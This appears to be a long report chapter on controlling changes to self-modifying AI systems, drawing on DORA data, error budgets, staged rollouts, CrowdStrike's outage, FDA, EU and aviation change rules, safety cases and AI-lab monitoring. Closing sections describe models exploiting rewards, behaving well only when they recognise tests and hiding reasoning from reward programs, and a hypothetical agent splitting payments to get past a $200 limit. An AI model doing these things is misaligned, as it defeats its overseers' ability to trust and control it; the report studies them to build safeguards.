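DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted in June and July 2025, and over 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative data. People who used AI more reported higher throughput but also more instability. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to TechTarget. DORA expresses its 2025 effects in standardized units, so only their direction can be compared with these percentages.

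These figures don't show that AI caused the instability. DORA, quoted in RedMonk (2025), describes them as a comparison of what two people with the same traits, environment and processes would report if one used AI more than the other. The survey didn't follow teams before and after they adopted AI, and each respondent reported both the AI use and the failures.

A newer DORA report, from June 2026, covers the return on AI spending. According to @IT's summary, *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), many organizations see productivity dip at first. Developers need extra time to check the larger volume of code, and testing and approval become bottlenecks.

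### Whether fast teams are also stable

Many software engineers believe that teams that release often also have fewer failures, because small changes are easier to test and diagnose. Suppose a team releases a week's 50 changes together and the release fails. Finding the bad change by repeatedly halving the batch may take six rounds of testing, and rolling back the release also removes 49 changes that may have been fine. If the team releases each change separately, it knows at once which one to undo.

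But part of the apparent link between speed and stability comes from how the change fail rate is calculated. The combined weekly release fails 39% of the time and each separate release fails 1% of the time, even though both approaches release the same number of faults, an average of one every two weeks. Causation could also run the other way, since a team with good tests and quick rollback can safely release more often.

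DORA's AI results count against a simple version of the claim, because throughput and instability rose together. Data from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing of software, show a similar pattern. In its analysis of 28 million automated runs, discussed by the consultancy Thoughtworks, average throughput rose 59% in a year. The success rate on the main branch, the shared version of the code from which teams usually release, fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. For the median team, activity rose 15% on side branches and fell 7% on the main branch. However, a failed run usually stops a change before release, so these figures don't show that users experienced more failures.

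### The reliability error budget

Google's site reliability engineering, its practice of running services with software engineering methods, turns the tradeoff into a number. A team sets a reliability target below 100%, and the gap is its reliability error budget, the amount of failure it permits itself in a period. For a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days, the budget is

*(1 − 0.999) × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes*

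An availability target of 99.99% would allow only 4.3 minutes of downtime in 30 days. A Google speaker argues in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything, because each step toward it costs more and benefits users less.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out what happens when a service uses up its error budget. The example service receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail 1,000 of them. Releases proceed as usual unless failures over the preceding four weeks exceed that limit. The team then halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. A one-hour outage exceeds the whole four-week budget, so it can keep releases frozen until the outage is four weeks old.

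The policy also requires a written investigation of any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or 200 failed requests in this example. The team may keep developing features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage, but it must work on reliability if its own bug did. Thurgood says the policy focuses on releases because changes cause roughly 70% of outages. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests first moving some effort from features to reliability. Finished changes also pile up during a freeze, and releasing them together afterward makes problems hard to diagnose.

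Unlike a false-promotion budget, a reliability error budget counts failures that users have already experienced, and it recovers as old failures leave the four-week window. It counts only the failures that its target measures. An agent that promptly charges a customer for bags that should be free still counts as available, so its operator would need a separate target for correct charges and a way to check a sample of charges.

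### A staged release step by step

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users and widens that share as results come in, which limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose a bad release breaks a service completely and the team takes 30 minutes to notice and reverse it. If every user has the new version, the failure uses 30 minutes of the month's 43-minute budget. If 1% of users have it, the loss averaged across all users is 0.3 minutes, and the budget could cover 144 such failures.

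The customer-service agent handles 100,000 conversations a day. The operator first sends a random 1% of customers to the new version, which gives about 1,000 conversations a day. Each customer should stay with one version, because switching may carry problems from one into the other. Many teams start with their own employees, which is a good way to find crashes but a poor way to measure performance, since employees ask for different things than customers do.

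A comparison group uses the old version during the same hours. Without it, the operator might blame the new version for problems caused by a storm that cancelled hundreds of flights, or miss a decline because the day was unusually easy. The comparison group could be another random 1% of customers or, for a more precise comparison, everyone who still has the old version.

Before the release, the operator also writes down which results will stop it. For the agent, one unauthorized payment might be enough, while a fall in the success rate needs a statistical test. Detecting the five-point drop discussed in the previous section takes about 860 conversations with each version, so a day at 1% exposure is enough. Someone who checks the results every hour needs an anytime-valid test, as explained earlier. The operator can reasonably stop a release on weaker evidence than promotion requires, because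 a false alarm only delays a good change.

If the rule triggers, the operator sends everyone back to the old version. That works only if the old version is still running and can read whatever the new one has written, such as records in a changed format. If the rule doesn't trigger, the operator might raise exposure to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with each stage long enough to include both busy and quiet periods.

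### What the early stages miss

A small first stage catches common failures that show up quickly. The table gives the chance that a rare harm occurs at least once before full release.

| Harm occurs once in | Chance of a case in 1,000 conversations | Chance of a case in 10,000 conversations | Cases per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1,000 |
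| 1,000 conversations | 63% | nearly 100% | 100 |
| 10,000 conversations | 10% | 63% | 10 |
| 100,000 conversations | 1% | 10% | 1 |

These are the chances that a case occurs. The chance that anyone notices it is lower, because a single wrong refund among 1,000 conversations may look like the mistakes the old version also made.

Delayed harm can go undetected through every stage of a rollout. A customer may not discover a wrong charge until the monthly card statement arrives, and an agent that saves a misleading note may not use it for weeks. Staging reduces the number of irreversible harms but doesn't undo them. If the new version deletes customers' records in 1% of conversations, a day at 1% exposure still destroys the records of about ten customers. Comparing the old and new versions can also fail when they share a system. If the new version overloads a common database, both groups slow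 down, and the difference between them looks small.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The Hacker News (2024) reported that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024, affecting millions of devices. The company's Falcon software includes a sensor that runs partly in the core of Windows, where one fault can crash the whole computer.

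CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New sensor releases contain code and go through extensive internal tests and Microsoft's certification. "Rapid Response Content" contains rules for recognizing new attack behavior. CrowdStrike treats these rules as configuration data, not code, and at the time delivered them from the cloud without a staged release.

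The fault had been in place since February, when a sensor release added a rule format with 21 fields. The code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first rules released in the new format, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked normally.

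One of two rules CrowdStrike released on 19 July required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checked rules before release approved it because it also expected 21 values. When a sensor applied the rule, it tried to read past the end of a list of 20 values, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* cites the company's trust in the March tests, the checking program and the earlier successful releases. But none of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that a rule using it would work.

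A first stage would probably have revealed this fault quickly, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If that stage had covered 1% of computers, about a hundredth as many would have crashed. Recovery was slower, with about 99% of sensors back online ten days later.

CrowdStrike's remedies covered several layers:

- Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values.
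- The sensor checks the length of the list before reading it.
- Tests try a specific value in every field, and every new rule gets its own test.
- New rules go to a small first group and then to successively larger ones, with time to collect data at each stage and rollback if problems appear.
- Customers can choose when and where to install rule updates.

The company also hired two outside firms to review the code and process.

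The update could crash a computer even though it was called "configuration". Operators of self-modifying agents could make the same mistake by releasing code changes in stages while sending edits to instructions or memory to every user at once.

### How often plausible changes help

A change that breaks nothing may still not help anyone, so companies run online controlled experiments, or A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare results. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often the tested ideas improved the company's chosen measure and calculates what share of statistically significant gains would be false. Power, in the last two columns, is the chance that a test detects a real improvement.

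| Company or product | Ideas that helped | False share of significant gains, 80% power | False share of significant gains, 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help. With 80% power, 80 of those pass. The other 900 have no effect, but 2.5% of them, or about 22, pass by luck. The rate is 2.5% because the usual two-sided 5% test splits its errors evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses. So about 22 of the 102 significant gains, or 22%, are false.

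Kohavi and colleagues warn that companies count successes differently, so the success rates are approximate. The calculation also assumes that every unsuccessful idea has no effect. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of ideas tested at Microsoft helped, a third made no clear difference and a third did harm. Harmful ideas rarely look like improvements, so the share of apparent improvements at Microsoft that are false may be nearer 3% than 5.9%.

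Small tests can produce large errors. A website published a test in which a redesigned page raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, from 3 of 82 to 12 of 75 (*p* = 0.009). Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a test would need about 41,600 visitors per version to detect even a 10% relative increase, and that this one had about a 3% chance of detecting it. At that power, 63% of statistically significant gains would be false, even if changes succeeded as often as they do at Microsoft. The test could have detected a true 337% increase, but Kohavi and colleagues had never seen one nearly that large in tens of thousands of experiments.

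In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team set its significance threshold at 1% and repeated any test with a *p*-value between 1% and 10%. A gate for a self-modifying system could do the same on fresh tasks, as long as its error limit accounts for both tests.

People had chosen all these ideas because they expected them to work. The success rates are close to those Hu and Tang found for later prompt rewrites, and most are too low for the quick greedy gate in the previous section to break even. The comparison is loose because website tests and agent tests measure different things, but in both cases a convincing reason for a change is a poor substitute for testing it.

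### When AI writes faster than people can review

Most software teams also have people review changes before release. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, and a colleague reads it before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

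The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues associated only part of that increase with AI use, estimating a gain of 1.46 times after comparing developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same months.

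| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Based on the before and after figures, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold.

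Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate can establish that review remained good. Review is supposed to control what gets merged, so a careless reviewer can have the same merge rate as a careful one who receives excellent submissions. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of writing a fix. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can stay in place for years. Reverts can also increase in number without becoming a larger share of pull requests. In one estimate, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests rose 1.8 times.

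Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones from AI-written code, because they had no records linking each fix to its cause. Developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature within two weeks of an AI-written change, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company had unlimited AI tools and many new code repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

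*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers, and finds that pull requests with traceable AI use typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other pull requests. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

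Some companies are expanding the checks that follow review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to the extra code changes. He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A team could check those decisions by having experienced developers reexamine a random sample of merged changes and count the faults the original review missed.

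## How safety regulators treat systems that keep changing

A safety regulator usually approves one version of a product. When the manufacturer changes it, the evidence for the approval may no longer apply, but fully reviewing every update delays useful corrections. If a diagnostic model misses two cases a day that a corrected version would catch, it will miss 180 such cases during a 90-day review. Skipping the review, however, could let through a correction that causes new mistakes. Regulators of medical devices, high-risk AI and aircraft therefore try to settle in advance which changes need a new review.

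### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medical device and some future changes to it at the same time if the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. Under a law passed in December 2022, a change that follows an authorized plan doesn't need a new application. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 edition explains each part in detail.

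The description lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining a model on new data or supporting another brand of scanner. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make each change, whether the change will go to every device or only to those at some hospitals, and whether a person or the software will install it. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests setting boundaries on what they can alter. No planned change may take the device outside its intended use.

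The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the installation of the update. Test data must stay separate from training data and should generally come from other sites. The manufacturer sets the passing score beforehand and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, which guards against the gradual decline (bio-creep) described earlier. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Rollback appears only in an appendix, where the questions for manufacturers to consider include whether to have a plan for it.

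In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. This addresses changes that do harm only in combination, but the manufacturer has to predict the interactions before any of the new versions exist.

### One change inside the plan and one outside it

The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model so that it finds more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

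The FDA leaves the numbers open, so suppose the original model finds 80% of misplaced tubes and the plan requires strong evidence that a new version finds more than 85%. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 400 new X-rays with misplaced tubes. The new version finds 360, or 90%, and passes because the 95% confidence interval starts at about 87%. If it had found 90 out of 100, also 90%, the interval would have started at about 83% and it would have failed. The manufacturer also has to check that false alarms haven't increased, because a model that flagged every X-ray would find all the misplaced tubes. If the new version also performs equally well on the additional machines, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, records the change and installs it without asking the FDA again.

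The manufacturer then uses the same X-rays to train a model that detects a collapsed lung. The new model is as accurate as the feeding-tube model, but the plan doesn't mention collapsed lungs, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. High accuracy isn't enough, because the FDA has never assessed what happens when the software misses a collapsed lung or raises a false alarm about one.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer carries it out differently from how the plan describes. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the change also needs a new submission.

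### Who decides, and how manufacturers use the plans

Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer decides whether each change fits it and has passed the plan's tests. The manufacturer summarizes its changes in later applications, but the FDA doesn't intend to review them again. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can face seizure of its products or a court order. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't lower a test's passing score on its own after failing it.

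An outside party therefore controls the gate, as recommended earlier for self-modifying systems, but the manufacturer runs the tests and interprets the results. A company that wants to release an update may find it easy to decide that a failed test was unrelated to the plan.

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A list of changes was reported for 90% of those plans, a testing protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unknown. Some companies may expect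 few changes, while others may be unable to describe future changes precisely enough. The figures don't show how many updates manufacturers have made under their plans or whether those updates helped patients.

Such plans suit a model that does one job and whose changes the manufacturer can list. Generative AI devices are harder to fit into them. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that can change through their prompts, guardrails or underlying model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is for discussion only and sets no policy.

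### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either

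- affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or
- changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu is unplanned but affects neither compliance nor purpose, so it isn't a substantial modification. Adding a component that scores video interviews could affect accuracy and bias, so it probably is one. Using the software to decide which current employees to dismiss would change its purpose.

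Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if they were determined in advance. The provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. The company could therefore plan to retrain its ranking model every month, with fixed limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants.

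It is less clear how the exception applies to an agent that rewrites its own instructions or code. A recital describes continued learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, which could cover such rewriting. But the more freedom an agent has, the harder it is to describe its changes beforehand. If a provider's plan is only that the agent will improve its instructions, an assessor has almost nothing to check. The definition also has no numerical threshold, so a provider could treat each of a hundred small edits as insignificant even if together they affect compliance.

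The Act also relies more on self-assessment than the FDA does. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment without an outside body. The same company can then write the plan, approve it and decide whether later changes comply with it, although authorities can investigate afterwards. For medical devices and some other products, an outside organization often takes part in the assessment under existing product law. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on a provider's legal duties, which raises the question of who is responsible when an agent modifies itself while a customer is using it.

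There is little experience with these rules so far, because the 2026 Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Change-impact analysis in aviation software

Aviation authorities base the amount of evidence they require on the worst effect a failure could have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the industry standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software meets the rules, as set out in its advisory circular AC 20-115D (2017). The standard has five levels, each with a number of objectives that developers must meet.

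| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition must independently affect the outcome of its decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
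| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Even a one-line edit to level A software is level A work, but the developer may not have to repeat every test. A change-impact analysis identifies which parts the edit could affect. The FAA's Order 8110.49, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003, since revised), lists what to examine, including the links from requirements to code and tests, the flow of data and control, spare memory and time, and the tools used to build the software.

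Suppose a flight computer repeats its work every 20 milliseconds and normally finishes with 2 milliseconds to spare. An edit makes the fuel display take 3 milliseconds longer. The display still works correctly, but another function may now finish late even though its code hasn't changed. The analysis should reveal this, and the developer then has to retest the other function as well.

Earlier evidence still counts for parts that the change can't affect. It may stop counting if the developer moves the software to a new processor or builds it with a different compiler. If the software takes on a more critical job, the developer has to supply the evidence required at the higher level. The analysis also helps determine who approves the change. Under US rules, major changes need closer review than minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or other characteristics that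 matter for safe flight. A company can approve a minor change by a method that the FAA has already accepted.

Regulatory review fails when reviewers don't learn how much a change matters. Boeing originally designed MCAS, a function on the 737 MAX, to push the nose down in certain high-speed conditions by moving part of the tail up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA certification engineers were unaware of it. Repeated activation of MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

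Change-impact analysis is difficult to apply to self-modifying AI because it depends on tracing how one part affects another. Retraining can alter a model's response to any input, and an agent reads a new instruction together with all its other instructions. Operators therefore often can't identify a part whose old test results clearly remain valid. Conventional software around the model is easier to separate. If a payment program enforces its own spending limit and the agent can't edit that program, the operator can keep relying on earlier tests of the limit.

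### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Regulators generally want any failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n bound explained earlier, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. With 1,000 computers running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

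*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether other statistical methods could avoid this problem. Developers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix faults, but the projection extends far beyond what they have observed. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions outvote one version's mistake. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But if one failure in 1,000 is shared, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, or 100 times as often. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving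 the reliability of the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a clean record can justify. Suppose someone starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for *T* hours without failing. A failure rate *r* now has a weight proportional to e^(−rT), because high rates make a clean record unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, e^(−rt), over these weights gives

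*chance of surviving another t hours = T/(T + t)*

Someone with no prior reason for confidence in a system who sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To believe that the chance of failure in the next hour is one in a billion, this person would need to see about a billion hours without a failure. Someone who already had strong reasons for confidence would need fewer, but those reasons need evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development practices, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof, and found that none of them could justify claims of such a low chance of failure.

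Software could still be this reliable, but these arguments imply that nobody can establish it by testing before use. DO-178C therefore requires developers to follow demanding methods and document the results, rather than measure their software's failure rate, although nobody can say exactly how much reliability each objective adds.

Frequent changes make it harder to show that any one version has a low failure rate. If 1,000 copies of an agent run continuously and the agent changes every day, each version collects only 24,000 hours of experience. If a version has no failures in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about one in 8,000 hours. Results from earlier versions can lower that figure only if there is good reason to think the changes didn't create new ways to fail.

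### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to include the reasons test results should apply to real use, which the results alone don't provide. It can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as tests, proofs and physical limits.

Suppose an operator claims that its customer-service agent can't overcharge anyone by more than $200. The argument is that the payment program refuses any charge above $200 and that the agent makes at most one charge per conversation. The operator supports these points with tests of the payment program and an inspection of the agent's tools. Later, the agent gives itself a rule to split large payments into two charges. The payment program still passes every test, but the agent can now overcharge someone by $400, so the safety case is no longer valid.

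A reviewer can find this problem if the safety case states the assumption about one charge per conversation. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) proposes drawing the argument as a network that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. When something changes, the reviewer starts from the affected item and follows the links to every claim that depends on it. For a self-modifying system, a gate could use the same links to identify which changes need a new review, though it would miss any unwritten assumption.

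### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns that, because of confirmation bias, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She argues that safety analysis should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

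The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is the best-known example. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that the original design and later modifications, including one for refueling in flight, had together created the danger. A recent safety case should have identified this danger, but many people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. When the contractor handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

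The Nimrod case shows that having a safety case is weak evidence of safety, although a competent one could have revealed the danger. A regulator can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed safety case by having independent reviewers try to find flaws in its argument before the decision, and by requiring the developer to state what finding would lead it to withdraw the system. If no plausible finding would change the decision, the safety case only justifies a decision already made.

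### What each regime fixes in advance

| Regime | Fixed in advance | Left to the developer | Urgent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Permitted changes, test methods and passing scores | Running the tests and deciding whether a change fits the plan | Quick if the plan covers it; otherwise other FDA rules apply |
| EU AI Act | Legal requirements, intended purpose and any planned changes | Usually the first assessment and the decision on whether a change is substantial | Provider must act immediately, if necessary by disabling or recalling the system |
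| Aviation software | Evidence required for each level of severity | The impact analysis and, for many minor changes, approval | Authority can order a repair or ground the aircraft |
| Safety case | The safety claim and the conditions of use | The choice of argument and evidence | Developer can restrict or stop use while revising the argument |

The FDA's plan gives developers the clearest answer before they make a change, but only for changes they can predict. The EU test covers every kind of change, which makes it vague. Aviation regulation handles unexpected changes better than either because the required evidence depends on what could go wrong, not on whether anyone planned the change. But it requires far more work per change than would be feasible for a system that modifies itself every day.

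A plan rarely covers an urgent repair, because a developer that had foreseen the fault would have fixed it before release, so the FDA has separate exceptions. Under its 2017 guidance on software changes, devices cleared through the agency's most common route usually don't need a new submission for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to its approved specification. The company still has to test and document the repair. In the EU, an urgent repair needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, but disabling the system doesn't. Authorities there can allow temporary use before an assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health.

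Going back to an approved version is often the fastest repair, because the evidence for its approval already exists. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive after Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on A320-family aircraft. Airlines could fix most of the about 6,000 affected aircraft within a few hours by reinstalling an earlier version of the software. The rest needed new hardware, which took longer.

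## How AI laboratories decide whether a change may proceed

AI laboratories now use their own models for much of the work of building new ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of production lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be slightly low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines also come from automatic tools. The figure counts lines of code, so it doesn't show how important they are. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

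Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Both the 80% and the 26% are therefore the company's own figures, and outsiders can't recalculate them.

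People still choose the goals and decide which model goes into use, so a laboratory is not a fully self-modifying system. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Anthropic tested Claude's judgment by having it suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A second copy of Claude, which knew how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the suggestion only about 20% of the time.

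Estimates of the overall speedup are lower than the code figures suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, then studied the company from the inside until October. Globaia summarizes METR's finding as about twice the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. The two estimates may not measure the same thing.

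Human review limits how much faster development can become. If review takes a share *r* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

*1 / [r + (1 − r)/s]*

If review takes 20% of a project's time and only the other work becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the project could only go five times as fast. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website, which makes it useful as an extra check.

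### What each decision requires

A model can be safe enough to train in isolation but not safe enough to use for office work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Giving the model tools requires a separate decision at each stage, because tools let it act on other systems.

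| Decision | What the model could reach | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | The research environment | Isolation from the live internet, monitoring, and evidence of aligned behavior during training |
| Allow tools in training or tests | Code execution and connected services | Stronger isolation, with monitoring required for its most capable models |
| Use the model internally | The wider internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | The model's alignment, limits built into the system, and live monitoring |
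| Release the model | Customers' data and systems | A further safety review of the model and its safeguards |

These requirements start earlier than they used to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. It required them during development as well only for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers external deployment but covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight.

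OpenAI both develops the model and runs the gate. It says that its Safety Advisory Group may review the gate's decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This makes the decisions more independent than if the training team made them, but less independent than if they were made by the outside authority that Gong and colleagues recommend.

Once a model is in internal use, the laboratory also has to control individual actions. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. These numbers measure the monitors' workload, not how much they miss. Estimating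 that would require people to examine a random sample of the actions the monitors allowed, or to test the monitors with planted violations like Soni's broken models.

### The case for continuing a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case for the run. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can appear as models grow, which makes it difficult to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

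The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines that came with this proposal. Under these guidelines, developers should remove training tasks with flaws that a model can exploit for reward, and penalize attempts to cheat, because rewarding an exploit teaches the model to look for more flaws. They should also track how often the model recognizes that it is being tested and set a level at which the run must stop, since good behavior in a recognized test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The programs that assign rewards should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that hides what it is doing.

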